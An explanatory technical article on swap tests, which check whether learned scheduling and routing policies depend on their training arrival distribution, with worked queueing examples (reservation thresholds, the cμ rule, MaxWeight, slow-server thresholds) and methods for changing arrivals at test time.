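# Testing whether a learned scheduling or routing policy depends on its training arrival distribution

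## Learned schedulers and the arrivals they train on

Scheduling is the allocation of limited capacity over time. In its simplest form, it means repeatedly choosing which waiting job to serve next, as a receptionist at a walk-in clinic with one doctor does each time the consulting room empties. Routing is the choice of which server or vehicle takes a request, as when a taxi dispatcher picks the car to send to a caller. A server here is anything that does the work, such as a doctor, a cashier or a computer. In both scheduling and routing, new jobs keep arriving while earlier ones wait, so a choice that looks fine now can turn out badly because of what arrives later.

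Many systems make these decisions by fixed rules such as first come first served. Researchers have also trained schedulers by reinforcement learning since at least 1995 (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*). *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a scheduler for computing clusters trained on simulated job arrivals to produce "workload-specific" policies. Simulated jobs follow an *arrival distribution*, which gives the probabilities of when jobs arrive and what kind they are. A policy that does well on these jobs may do so partly because of that distribution. A *swap test* checks for this by running the trained policy, without retraining, on arrivals from a different distribution. The review by Liu and colleagues finds support for good performance under specified operating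 regimes and for transfer within bounds, but no evidence of general transfer across tasks.

### How training fits a policy to arrivals

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) describes a small routing problem in which jobs of random size arrive at random times and a load balancer sends each one to one of two equally fast servers. The *state* is the information available for the decision, here the two queue lengths. The *action* is the choice of server. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Here it is minus the time since the last action multiplied by the number of jobs in the queues, so long queues lower the total reward more the longer they last. A *policy* is any rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions.

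Penalising queues encourages fast completion. By Little's law, the average number of jobs in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time a job spends there, so at a given arrival rate, shorter queues mean jobs finish sooner on average.

Reinforcement learning searches for a high-scoring policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network whose weights start out random. A simulator draws a sequence of arrivals, the network makes every decision, and the training program adds up the rewards. The program then adjusts the weights so that actions followed by a better total than expected become more probable, and actions followed by a worse total become less probable. It repeats this over many sequences. In the simplest case, the weights stay fixed once training ends and the policy is deployed.

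The arrivals themselves make this difficult, because a good decision followed by a burst of large jobs can score worse than a bad one followed by a quiet spell. Mao and colleagues therefore compared each run with the result expected on the same arrival sequence. In the two-server example, this cut the variance of the weight updates fifty-fold and raised the reward in testing by 33%. They also proved that the correction leaves the updates unbiased, so it removes the noise from individual sequences without changing the training target, which is the average reward under the distribution that the simulator draws from.

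### Arrivals as an exogenous input

A load balancer's decisions don't change which job arrives next. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) builds a formal model on this fact. It adapts the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in which the present state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The adapted version, the Exo-MDP, splits the state into an endogenous part $x_t$, such as queues, which responds to actions, and exogenous inputs $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$, such as arrivals, which do not. The paper's main case is a cloud operator who places virtual machines on physical ones. How good a placement turns out to be depends largely on later requests, which the placement does not directly affect.

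At step $t$ the policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$ from the state $s_t = (x_t, \xi_1, \dots, \xi_{t-1})$, that is, from the current queues and the arrivals so far. Then the next input $\xi_t$ comes in, and the queues move on by a known rule, $x_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)$. Training seeks the policy with the largest value of

$$J_P(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t, \xi_t)\right],$$

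where $r$ is the reward and $P$ is the arrival distribution. $P$ enters in exactly one place, the subscript under the expectation. The rule $f$ does not contain it, nor does the reward, and the policy does not receive it as an input. But $P$ decides how much each possible future counts in the average, so it helps decide which policy comes out on top.

A policy can be chosen using $P$ without being sensitive to $P$ or containing much information about it. In a toy example from Sinclair and colleagues, a sailor picks one of two routes before the wind is known. With an east wind (probability 0.49), the trip takes 100 time units on route 1 and 1 on route 2; with a west wind, it takes 50 and 51. The averages are 74.5 and 26.5, so the best policy is "always route 2", and nobody could recover the 0.49 by inspecting that policy. If the east wind instead has probability $p$, the averages become $50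 + 50p$ and $51 - 50p$, so route 2 remains the better choice for every $p$ above 0.01.

In practice, the training program cannot compute the average over $P$, so it averages over $N$ sampled or recorded sequences. A policy can then score well by fitting chance features of those sequences. Sinclair and colleagues prove a guarantee for their training method that includes an error term for this effect, and the term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. More data therefore brings the policy closer to what is good under $P$, but the guarantee does not cover arrivals from other distributions.

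Sinclair and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that actions don't affect arrivals is an approximation. For example, a clinic known for long waits will lose patients. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) discusses a related problem, that logs can omit unmet demand. A shop doesn't record the sales it misses when it is out of stock, and a ride-hailing firm doesn't record users who leave when no driver is free. A simulator built on such logs samples from recorded demand, whose distribution may differ from that of actual demand.

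### What a trained policy may contain

Suppose a computing service handles short and long jobs. One server is free and a long job is waiting, but the trained policy leaves the server idle in case a short job arrives. At least four things in the network could produce this decision.

The policy may have memorised an arrival sequence. If it trained on only a few sequences, the current pattern of queues may be enough to identify which one is running, and the policy can act on the fact that a short job arrived next in that sequence. Work on video games and simulated robots showed in 2018 that trained agents can memorise their training environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites findings that agents have a high capacity to memorise particular game levels, and that techniques meant to prevent this, such as random starting points, often fail. *A Dissection of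 Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied the number of random seeds in training and tested on 100 others. In a simple environment, the overfitting was gone by about ten seeds. That number probably doesn't carry over to queues, where one sequence can contain thousands of arrivals.

The network could instead hold statistics of the arrivals. Suppose 80% of the training arrivals were short jobs, so keeping a server free for them worked well on average, and the weights now encode that behavior. An *absorbed distribution* is a training arrival distribution that shapes the policy's decisions through its fixed weights, although the policy does not observe it at test time. The number 80% need not appear in the network in any recognizable form, just as 0.49 does not appear in the rule "always route 2".

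A third possibility is a *distribution-agnostic rule*, which uses no knowledge of the arrival distribution, such as "always keep one server in reserve". Such rules can be very good. According to Mao and colleagues, the optimal policy in the two-server routing problem is to send each job to the shorter queue, a rule that uses neither the arrival rate nor job sizes. Their network came close to this policy when they trained it with the noise correction, but struggled to find it without the correction. So training may not find a simple rule even when one exists.

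The network could instead contain a procedure that estimates the arrivals from recent history, and keeps the server free only because most of the last hundred jobs were short. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) train policies for ordering stock, where customer demand replaces arrivals. They object that many studies give the policy the parameters of the demand distribution, which real shops don't have. Their own policies receive a window of past demand and have to predict future demand implicitly from it.

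All four mechanisms leave the same server idle on the training arrivals, so observing the policy there can't distinguish them. A swap test tries to do so by changing the arrivals. If short jobs drop to 20% of arrivals, a policy that estimates the distribution from history should eventually stop keeping the server idle, while a policy that absorbed the distribution in training should continue. The fixed reserve rule also continues, which is one reason the result needs careful interpretation. Real networks may well combine these mechanisms.

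It is good scheduling for a policy to use the arrival distribution it learned in training, as long as that distribution holds. Decima was designed to learn policies fitted to a workload. Sinclair and colleagues go further and call policies that ignore demand "highly sub-optimal" for resource management. Relying on the learned distribution becomes a problem when arrivals change while the policy's weights stay fixed.

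### New draws and changed distributions

A policy can be tested on new arrival sequences drawn either from its training distribution or from a different one. The usual terms for these tests come from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). *Zero-shot* means that the policy gets no further training on the test conditions and no data from them in advance, though it may still adapt within a single run. A *context* is whatever fixes the conditions of a run, such as a game level or a friction coefficient. The test measures independent and identically distributed (IID) generalisation if training and test contexts come from the same distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation if they come from different ones.

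Scheduling papers commonly report IID tests. Mao and colleagues tested on 100 unseen input sequences from the same process as the training sequences. In one experiment, Sinclair and colleagues trained on the first half of a month of real virtual-machine requests and tested on days from the second half. Treating this as an IID test assumes that both halves follow the same distribution. IID tests are worth running, but Kirk and colleagues write that testing on held-out random seeds "does not test for zero-shot generalisation beyond avoiding memorising". For the four possible contents, one would expect roughly the following.

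| The policy contains | New sequences, same distribution | Sequences from a changed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised sequence | Decisions get worse | Decisions get worse |
| An absorbed distribution | Decisions stay good | Decisions may no longer suit the arrivals |
| A distribution-agnostic rule | Decisions stay as they were | Same rule, as good as it happens to be there |
| An estimate from history | Decisions stay good | Worse at first, then better if the estimate catches up |

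Only the right-hand column separates an absorbed distribution from the two entries below it.

When the experimenter controls the conditions directly, Kirk and colleagues further distinguish interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation. For example, *load* is the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which the servers can do it. If a policy is trained at loads between 0.5 and 0.7, a test at 0.6 is interpolation and a test at 0.9 is extrapolation. Combinatorial interpolation lies between these. In that case, training covers a range of loads with one mix of jobs and a range of mixes at one load, and the test pairs a moderately different load with a moderately different mix. Training under a single arrival distribution covers only one context, so any change of load or mix takes the policy outside its training conditions.

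Later papers do not all define out-of-distribution in the same way. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses the term for settings where the training and test distributions have different *supports*, the support being the set of cases a distribution can produce. Suppose a policy is trained on a mix of 80% short and 20% long jobs and tested on the reverse. If the context is the type of a single job, the supports are identical, since both types occur in training and testing, but if the context is the mix, the supports do not overlap, since training and testing each use a single, different mix. Treating the job type as the context understates the change. The policy has seen both types of job, but practically never in the test proportions, since the chance of 20 or fewer short jobs in a hundred independent arrivals from the training distribution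 is below $10^{-36}$.

In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) calls a policy context-oblivious if it takes only the state as input, and context-aware if it also takes the context, either directly or as an estimate from a history of observations. He calls a context *allogenic* if the environment imposes it and the agent cannot influence it, which describes arrivals in an Exo-MDP. His toy example has two actions and two hidden contexts, and the reward is 1 only when the action's number differs from the context's. A context-oblivious policy cannot learn which action is right, however long it trains.

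The standard measure of how badly a policy generalises is the *generalisation gap*, its training score minus its test score, or $J_P(\pi) - J_Q(\pi)$ where $Q$ is the test distribution. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero and because the two scores may not be comparable. The second problem is clear in queues. Suppose the arrival rate doubles and the operator adds enough servers to keep the average time in the system unchanged. By Little's law, the average number of jobs present doubles, and if the reward penalises each job present, the penalty per hour doubles too. The gap is then large even though customers spend no longer in the system on average. To tell whether the policy's decisions got worse, one has to compare its score with another policy's score on the same new arrivals.

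## When the best decision depends on the arrival distribution

A natural reference for a swap test is a *specialist*, a policy trained, or solved exactly, for the arrival distribution used in the test. The *mismatch loss* is the specialist's score minus the score of the policy under test, both measured on the test arrivals. A policy with an absorbed distribution shows no mismatch loss when the arrivals change if the decisions that were best under the old arrivals are still best under the new ones, as they are in several well-known queueing problems.

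### One server and two kinds of job

In this example, a server handles one job at a time and has no waiting room, so a job that arrives while the server is busy is lost. A job takes one unit of time on average (service rate 1). Jobs arrive at random, independently of one another, as a Poisson process with a total rate of 2 per unit of time. A high-value job earns a reward of 3 and a low-value job earns 1. An idle server may turn a low-value job away, but only to stay free for a high-value job that may arrive soon. The share of high-value jobs, $p$, determines the *class mix*, the proportion of arrivals in each class.

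Suppose a policy accepts certain classes, and jobs of those classes arrive at a combined rate $a$. The server then alternates between idle spells, which last $1/a$ on average, and jobs, which last 1. Each cycle takes $1 + 1/a$ on average and brings in the pay for one job. If class $i$ arrives at rate $\lambda_i$ and pays $r_i$, the average pay of an accepted job is $\sum \lambda_i r_i / a$, summed over the accepted classes. Dividing pay by time gives the reward rate:

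$$\frac{\sum \lambda_i r_i / a}{1 + 1/a} = \frac{\sum \lambda_i r_i}{1 + a}.$$

High-value jobs arrive at rate $2p$ and low-value jobs at rate $2(1-p)$. Refusing low-value jobs therefore earns $6p/(1+2p)$, and accepting everything earns $(2+4p)/3$.

| Share of high-value jobs, $p$ | Refusing low-value jobs earns | Accepting all earns | Better decision | Mismatch loss of "always refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
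| 0.8 | 1.846 | 1.733 | Refuse | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.333 | 1.200 | Refuse | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Either | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.857 | 0.933 | Accept | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | Accept | 0.300 |

Refusing low-value jobs is best when $p$ is above 0.25, and accepting them is best when $p$ is below 0.25. A low-value job gives a reward of 1 and occupies the server for one unit of time on average. In that time, a server that refuses low-value jobs earns an average reward of $6p/(1+2p)$, which is more than 1 exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. Accepting only a fraction of the low-value jobs is never better than accepting all or none of them, because the reward rate is monotonic in that fraction.

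Suppose that training at $p = 0.8$ produces a network that refuses every low-value job. At $p = 0.4$ its earnings drop by 28%, from 1.846 to 1.333, but the mismatch loss is zero because the specialist for 0.4 also refuses low-value jobs. The network's policy could depend entirely on the training mix, and this test would not detect it. The dependence does show at $p = 0.2$, the reverse of the training mix, where the network earns 0.857 and the specialist for 0.2 earns 0.933. That loss is about 8% of the specialist's score. It is much smaller than the network's fall from 1.846 to 0.857, which comes mostly from the shortage of high-value jobs.

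Reversing the class mix doesn't guarantee a useful test either. Which decision is better depends only on how often high-value jobs arrive. Refusing low-value jobs is better when that rate is above a threshold of 0.5 per unit of time. Suppose the experimenter reverses the mix, cutting the share of high-value jobs from 0.8 to 0.2, but also doubles the total arrival rate to 4. High-value jobs then arrive at rate 0.8, still above the threshold. Refusing low-value jobs earns 1.333 and accepting everything earns 1.120, so the old decision remains correct.

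### The condition for a swap test to have power

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Let $\pi_P$ and $\pi_Q$ be the best policies under the training arrivals $P$ and the test arrivals $Q$. With $J_Q$ again the average reward under $Q$, the quantity that matters is

$$L = J_Q(\pi_Q) - J_Q(\pi_P),$$

which is the mismatch loss of a perfectly trained policy. If $L$ is zero, a swap from $P$ to $Q$ cannot expose the absorbed distribution in such a policy, however long the test runs.

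Even if $L$ is positive, the runs must be long enough to distinguish it from the randomness of the arrivals. With exponentially distributed service times and $p = 0.2$, independent runs of "always refuse" and "accept all" must each last roughly 1,800 time units, or about 3,700 arrivals, before the expected difference reaches twice its standard error. At $p = 0.1$, the difference is four times as large and about 80 time units are enough.

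The formula also assumes that $P$ determines a single best policy. If every training job is high-value ($p = 1$), no low-value jobs arrive, so a network that would refuse them and one that would accept them both earn 2. The trained network's response to its first low-value job then depends on incidental details of training, and a test at $p = 0.2$ would mostly measure the effect of those details.

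### Priorities that do not use arrival rates

If the server has a waiting room and serves every job, the only decision is the order of service. Each waiting job of class $i$ costs $c_i$ per time step, and a server working on a job of class $i$ finishes it in that step with probability $\mu_i$. The *cμ rule* ranks the classes by $c_i\mu_i$ and always serves the highest-ranked class that has a job waiting. Krishnasamy, Arapostathis and colleagues (2018) recount in *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* that this rule gives the lowest expected total cost of any policy when there is one server and cost is proportional to queue length.

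The ranking does not use arrival rates. Serving class $i$ for one step removes $\mu_i$ jobs on average, each of which would otherwise have kept adding $c_i$ per step to the cost, so a step of service lowers the cost per step by $c_i\mu_i$ on average. The order of service does not affect when new jobs arrive. It also does not affect how long the server stays busy before the system empties, provided that the server never idles while work is waiting.

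Suppose short jobs have a holding cost of 1 per step and finish with probability 0.5 per step, while long jobs have a holding cost of 3 and finish with probability 0.1. Multiplying holding cost by completion probability gives 0.5 for short jobs and 0.3 for long ones, so short jobs go first. If short jobs arrive at 0.08 per step and long jobs at 0.02, the load is 0.36. Swapping the arrival rates raises the load to 0.84 and makes the queues much longer, but short jobs still go first. A network that learned this order under the first mix therefore has no mismatch loss under the second, or under any other mix the server can keep up with.

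Krishnasamy and colleagues also studied a scheduler that is given neither the arrival rates nor the service rates. It estimates the service rates from the jobs it has served and applies the cμ rule to those estimates. The total extra cost, compared with using the true service rates, stays below a fixed constant however long the system runs, even though the scheduler never estimates the arrival rates. A swap test that changes only how often each class arrives therefore has no power on such a system, whereas changing the size of the jobs within a class changes $\mu_i$ and can reverse the ranking of the classes.

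All this depends on having one server and linear costs. Krishnasamy and colleagues show that with several servers, the cμ rule can let a queue grow without bound even though another policy would keep every queue stable. Suppose server 1 handles only class A, server 2 handles both A and B, all service rates are 1, and A jobs have the higher waiting cost. If each class arrives at rate 0.9, dedicating one server to each class keeps both queues stable. But the cμ rule puts both servers on class A whenever two or more A jobs are present. If servers can switch jobs at any moment, this takes up 28% of server 2's time, and the remaining 72% is too little for class B. The same rule is stable if B jobs arrive at rate 0.5 instead, so whether this priority order is a good choice depends on the arrival rates.

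The *generalised cμ rule* covers costs that are not linear. As given in *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020), it ranks each class by its service rate times the cost of slightly lengthening its current queue. It doesn't use arrival rates either, but its proof of optimality assumes heavy traffic, where the load approaches 1. Outside that regime it can do badly, as *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) illustrates with jobs that cost nothing until they miss a deadline and a great deal afterwards. The rule gives these jobs priority only once they are late. A better policy would start them earlier, and how much earlier presumably depends on how much other work is likely to arrive in the meantime.

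There are also strong grounds for thinking that the best policy in Mao and colleagues' two-server routing problem, joining the shorter queue, does not depend on arrivals. Hyytiä (2014), in *Optimal routing of fixed size jobs to two parallel servers*, traces proofs that this policy is optimal back to 1977 and cites one from 1978 that allows arbitrary arrivals. That proof assumes identical servers and jobs whose chance of finishing in the next moment never falls as they run. Under those conditions, swapping the arrival times cannot cause a mismatch loss in a network that has learned to join the shorter queue.

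### MaxWeight and the choice of score

Neighbouring transmitters in a radio network interfere, so only some sets of links can be active at once. *Stability Properties of Constrained Queueing Systems and Scheduling Policies for Maximum Throughput*, a 1992 technical report, studies which queues a scheduler can keep stable under such constraints. *MaxWeight* is a family of scheduling rules for this problem. *A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2025) describes a simple version for one server and several queues. At each step, the server multiplies each queue's length by the number of packets it could currently send from that queue, then serves the queue with the largest product. If queue 1 holds ten packets and can send one, while queue 2 holds four and can send three, the products are 10 and 12, so the server chooses queue 2.

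MaxWeight uses only what the server can see at that moment. It serves the queue with the largest product of length and service rate. A queue with heavy arrivals gets longer, so its product rises and the server chooses it more often, without needing to know the arrival rate. Wigmore and colleagues note that MaxWeight policies can often stabilise any network that some policy could stabilise, without knowledge of its dynamics, but that they may not minimise objectives such as delay.

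Minimising delay is harder. Wigmore and colleagues computed a near-optimal policy for two identical queues, each receiving a packet with probability 0.4 per step. When both links could send the same number of packets, that policy served the longer queue, as MaxWeight would. When one link was faster, a curve separated the states where the policy served queue 1 from those where it served queue 2. MaxWeight's boundary is always a straight line, so the two policies must disagree in some states.

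The power of a swap test therefore depends on the score as well as the arrivals. If the score only measures whether the queues stay bounded, a network that has learned something like MaxWeight will match any specialist as long as the new arrivals stay within capacity. If the score is average delay, a specialist tuned to the arrival rates may do better, though perhaps only slightly.

### Thresholds for reserving capacity

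The one-server example is the smallest case of a *reservation rule*, which keeps capacity free for valuable jobs. The telephone version holds back a few lines for the more valuable calls. With more servers, the rule must also specify how many to hold back.

With a second server and everything else in the example unchanged, the policy can reserve no server, reserve one by accepting low-value jobs only when both servers are free, or reserve both by refusing all low-value jobs. The reward rate, calculated from how often zero, one or two servers are busy, is $0.6(2+4p)$ with no reservation and $(2+16p)/(3+2p)$ with one server reserved. The two rates are equal at $p = 1/3$. Reserving no server is best below that value, reserving one is best between $1/3$ and about 0.81, and reserving both is best above about 0.81.

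A policy trained at $p = 0.8$ would therefore reserve one server, which is still the best decision at $p = 0.4$. At $p = 0.2$, that policy earns 1.529, while the specialist, which reserves nothing, earns 1.680. As with one server, the best decision changes as $p$ falls, but the crossing point is 0.33 instead of 0.25. A test at $p = 0.3$ could therefore detect dependence on the training distribution in the two-server system but not in the one-server system.

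The best decision can also depend on how full a server is. *Load balancing with heterogeneous schedulers* (2018) proves, for a simplified version of a load-balancing problem, that an optimal policy accepts jobs at a server until it has a certain number of users, then blocks new ones.

### Thresholds for using a slow server

A shop might have one queue, a quick cashier and a slow one. If the quick cashier is busy and only one customer is waiting, that customer may get out sooner by waiting for the quick cashier than by going to the slow one. If twenty are waiting, it makes sense to use both. Lin and Kumar (1984), in *Optimal control of a queueing system with two heterogeneous servers*, proved that when arrivals are Poisson, service times are exponential and jobs cannot change servers midway, the best policy is to keep the fast server working whenever possible and give the slow server a job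 only when the queue length exceeds a threshold.

Efrosinin, Stepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Approximations in Performance Analysis of a Controllable Queueing System with Heterogeneous Servers*, give an approximate formula for the threshold that makes the role of arrivals easy to see. Let the fast server work at rate $\mu_1$ and the slow one at $\mu_2$, with jobs arriving at a rate $\lambda$ below $\mu_1$. While the fast server works alone, the queue shrinks at rate $\mu_1 - \lambda$. Moving one job out of a queue of $q$ jobs saves a total of $q/(\mu_1-\lambda)$ in waiting time before the queue empties. The price is that the moved job spends $1/\mu_2$ in service instead of $1/\mu_1$. The move pays off when

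$$q > (\mu_1 - \lambda)\left(\frac{1}{\mu_2} - \frac{1}{\mu_1}\right).$$

In a system where a fast server does ten jobs an hour and a slow server does one, the best time to start the slow server depends on the arrival rate. At one arrival per hour, it should start when nine jobs are waiting. At five per hour, it should start when five are waiting, and at nine per hour, it should start immediately. A policy trained at one arrival per hour would therefore leave the slow server idle far too often at nine.

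Smaller changes may have no effect, because queue lengths are whole numbers. In this example the threshold is five at both 4.5 and 5.5 arrivals per hour. *Optimal Control of a Heterogeneous Two Server Queue in Light Traffic* (1990) proves that once the arrival rate is small enough, the best threshold is the one for a system where no further jobs arrive. Swapping one very light load for another therefore reveals nothing. For jobs of fixed size, Hyytiä measures the threshold in time instead of jobs. When one server is much faster than the other, the threshold approaches $(1-\rho)/\nu_2$, where $\rho$ is the load and $1/\nu_2$ is the time the slow server needs for a job. This limit falls by a factor of five as the load rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

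The best threshold changes with the arrivals, but the form of the rule is much more robust. *Extension of the Optimality of the Threshold Policy* (1987) proves that a threshold rule is optimal for two servers and arbitrary arrivals, subject to some conditions. A proof for more than two servers was long missing. Wang, Ameen and colleagues (2026) proved the result for one fast server and two identical slow ones in *Optimality of a Threshold Policy for a Queueing System*, using core ideas that the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro generated and the researchers verified. Their policy uses one threshold for sending a job to the first slow server and another, at least as high, for the second.

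A network could have learned a general rule about queues (use the slow server only when the queue is long) together with a threshold that is right only for its training arrivals. A swap test would detect the threshold but not the general rule, unless the comparison also included a policy without any threshold.

Even when the best threshold changes, keeping the old one may do little harm. Efrosinin and colleagues report that being off by one in a threshold has practically no effect on the average number of jobs in the system. Using every server at every opportunity had a larger effect, raising the average from 4.08 jobs to 4.86 in their simulation of five unequal servers. They also replaced the Poisson arrivals with four other patterns that had the same mean and variance of the time between arrivals. With the original thresholds, the average number of jobs ranged from 3.86 to 4.49 across these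 patterns. Those thresholds still beat the four alternatives they tried in every case but one, where somewhat lower thresholds did slightly better. In this system, then, changing only the shape of the arrival distribution changed the score but caused little or no mismatch loss.

### Checking a swap before relying on it

For a small system, one can calculate $L$ before training any network by solving for the best policy under each set of arrivals and running both policies on the test arrivals. The calculation quickly becomes too large as servers are added, because the method of Efrosinin and colleagues has $2^K(W+1)$ states for $K$ servers and room for $W$ waiting jobs. That is about 103,000 states for the ten servers and 100 waiting places they handled, and far too many to compute for a hundred servers.

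Real systems can also have many job classes and arrival rates that change by the hour. Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2025), in *Dynamic Scheduling of a Multiclass Queue in the Halfin-Whitt Regime*, modelled a bank's call centre with 17 classes of caller, who may hang up while waiting. They could solve versions with two or three classes exactly, but for the full problem they could only compare their policy with the best of many benchmark policies. For a system of that size, an experimenter can train one specialist on the old arrivals and another on the new ones, or solve a scaled-down model and hope that its crossing points are close to the full system's.

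Without such a check, a mismatch loss of zero may mean only that the problem is insensitive to the change. In the one-server example at $p = 0.4$, a network that learned the 80% mix during training earns exactly as much as one that correctly estimates the new mix from recent arrivals.

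## How to change the arrivals at test time

An experimenter can change how fast jobs arrive, how they are spaced, the order in which different kinds arrive, how common each kind is, and which kinds exist at all. Replacing one recorded workload with another changes all of these together. *RLScheduler* (2019) describes a test in which a scheduler trained on the job log of one computing system handled the logs of others without "catastrophic scheduling decisions". That result is useful to someone deciding whether to install the scheduler, but if the scheduler had failed, the test would not have shown which difference between the logs caused the failure. Changing one property at a time is more informative, although this is harder than it sounds with queues.

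### New draws from the training distribution

The mildest change is to use a new random seed while keeping the training distribution. This is the IID test described earlier, which can reveal whether the policy has memorised its training sequences. It should come first, because an experimenter who skipped it could mistake memorisation of those sequences for dependence on the distribution.

Sequences from one source can differ greatly in difficulty. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) examines 100 consecutive batches of 256 jobs from logs of graphics processors (GPUs) and finds that the pressure on the system is highly bursty. In a quiet stretch, most jobs barely wait whatever the scheduler does, so a scheduler can look effective when its decisions hardly matter. It helps to run every policy on the same sequences, so that all of them face the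 same quiet stretches, and to run many sequences. The *RLScheduler* results are averages over 10 sampled sequences, while *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) simulates 100,000 for each condition of a small queue.

When the arrivals come from a recorded log, randomly assigning whole days to training or testing comes closer to drawing new test arrivals from the training distribution than cutting the log in half does.

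### Reversing the class mix

Reversal keeps the same job types but swaps the frequencies of the common and rare ones. It is meant to show whether a policy depends on the training mix. The main pitfall is that reversal usually changes the load too.

Suppose one server handles short jobs of size 1 and long jobs of size 4. In training, 80% of the jobs are short, and jobs arrive as a Poisson process at rate 0.5. The mean size is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$, so the load is $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$. Reversing the mix, so that 80% of the jobs are long, raises the mean size to 3.4 and the load to 1.7. Work then arrives faster than the server can do it, so the queue grows without bound under every policy. To bring the load back to 0.8, the experimenter has to lower the arrival rate to $0.8/3.4 \approx 0.235$.

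Even at equal load, the reversed stream is harder in one respect. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before service under first come first served, for Poisson arrivals at rate $\lambda$, job size $S$ and load $\rho$:

$$W = \frac{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The mean squared size is 4 in the training mix and 13 in the reversed one, so the wait under first come first served rises from $0.5 \times 4/0.4 = 5.0$ to $0.235 \times 13/0.4 \approx 7.65$. This 53% increase occurs because an arrival that finds the server busy is now more likely to be stuck behind a long job. First come first served involves no learning, so the increase can't be a sign that the policy depends on its training distribution.

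The table adds a rule that serves short jobs first and lets each job finish once it has started.

| Short/long mix | Arrival rate | Load | Mean wait, first come first served | Mean wait, short jobs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 20/80 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| 20/80 | 0.235 | 0.8 | 7.65 | 6.74 |
| 80/20 | 0.235 | 0.376 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Among rules that let jobs finish and never idle while work is waiting, serving short jobs first gives the lowest mean wait under either mix. If a network learned this rule, its mean wait would more than double after the reversal, from 3.00 to 6.74, but it would have no mismatch loss against a specialist limited to the same class of rules.

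The choice of score can reverse the result. By Little's law, the average number of jobs waiting under first come first served falls from 2.5 to 1.8 between the two streams. The rule's score therefore worsens if the reward penalises the average wait per job, but improves if the reward penalises the number of waiting jobs.

If the two classes differ in size, reversing an 80/20 mix changes the mean size, so the arrival rate and the load cannot both stay fixed. The first and third rows of the table have the same load, but the arrival rate falls by more than half, with the average gap between arrivals growing from 2 to 4.25. A network that uses the time since the last arrival could perform worse because of that change alone.

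The last row controls for this by keeping the training mix and changing only the arrival rate, to the value used in the reversal. If the network does as well as the reference policies in that row, the longer gaps are probably not what hurts it under the reversed mix. The control is imperfect because its load is only 0.376, and decisions matter less when few jobs are waiting.

Making the server 2.125 times faster keeps both the rate and the load constant, but short jobs then take 0.47 time units and long ones 1.88, durations that never occurred in training. It is better to use classes that differ in value instead of size, as in the earlier one-server example, where reversing the mix did not change the load. Another option is to use three size classes, since different mixes can then have the same mean size. For sizes 1, 2 and 4, shares of 60%, 10% and 30% give a mean size of 2, and so do shares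 of 20%, 70% and 10%, so an experimenter can switch between these mixes without changing the rate or the load. At load 0.8, the first-come-first-served wait still falls from 5.8 to 4.6, so the comparison still has to include the fixed rule.

### Perturbing the mix

A milder test slightly changes the share of each job type instead of reversing the mix. *Deliberate Planning of 3D Bin Packing on Packing Configuration Trees* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a learned policy for packing boxes that arrive one at a time. The policy places each box without knowing the next one, and is scored by the share of the container's volume it fills. Packing has no queue, so the test doesn't have to keep load in balance.

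The boxes came from a fixed set of 125 items. Zhao and colleagues multiplied each item's probability by $1-\delta_i$, with $\delta_i$ drawn at random from a range of up to ±100%, and rescaled the results to sum to one. They kept the new probabilities fixed throughout each sequence. At the widest range, an item's weight could fall to zero or double before rescaling.

The tests covered three versions of the task: stable stacking of boxes of equal density, free rotation with no stability requirement, and stable stacking of boxes of varying density.

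| Disturbance | Stable, equal density | Free rotation | Stable, varying density |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 86.0% | 75.7% |
| Up to ±20% | 75.6% | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Up to ±60% | 75.5% | 85.8% | 75.5% |
| Up to ±100% | 75.8% | 85.5% | 75.3% |

Across all the ranges tested, utilisation never fell by more than 0.7% of its original value, and larger disturbances didn't consistently do more harm.

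This is weaker evidence of robustness than "±100%" suggests, because with 125 items the individual disturbances largely cancel. If the original probabilities are equal and the disturbances are uniform, the widest range typically shifts the average item volume by about 5% of the standard deviation of volumes in the set. Reversing the 80/20 mix above shifts the mean job size by 1.5 standard deviations, about thirty times as far. The comparison also includes no fixed rule or specialist for the disturbed probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate mismatch loss. The policy may have learned the training probabilities and not needed to change its placements much.

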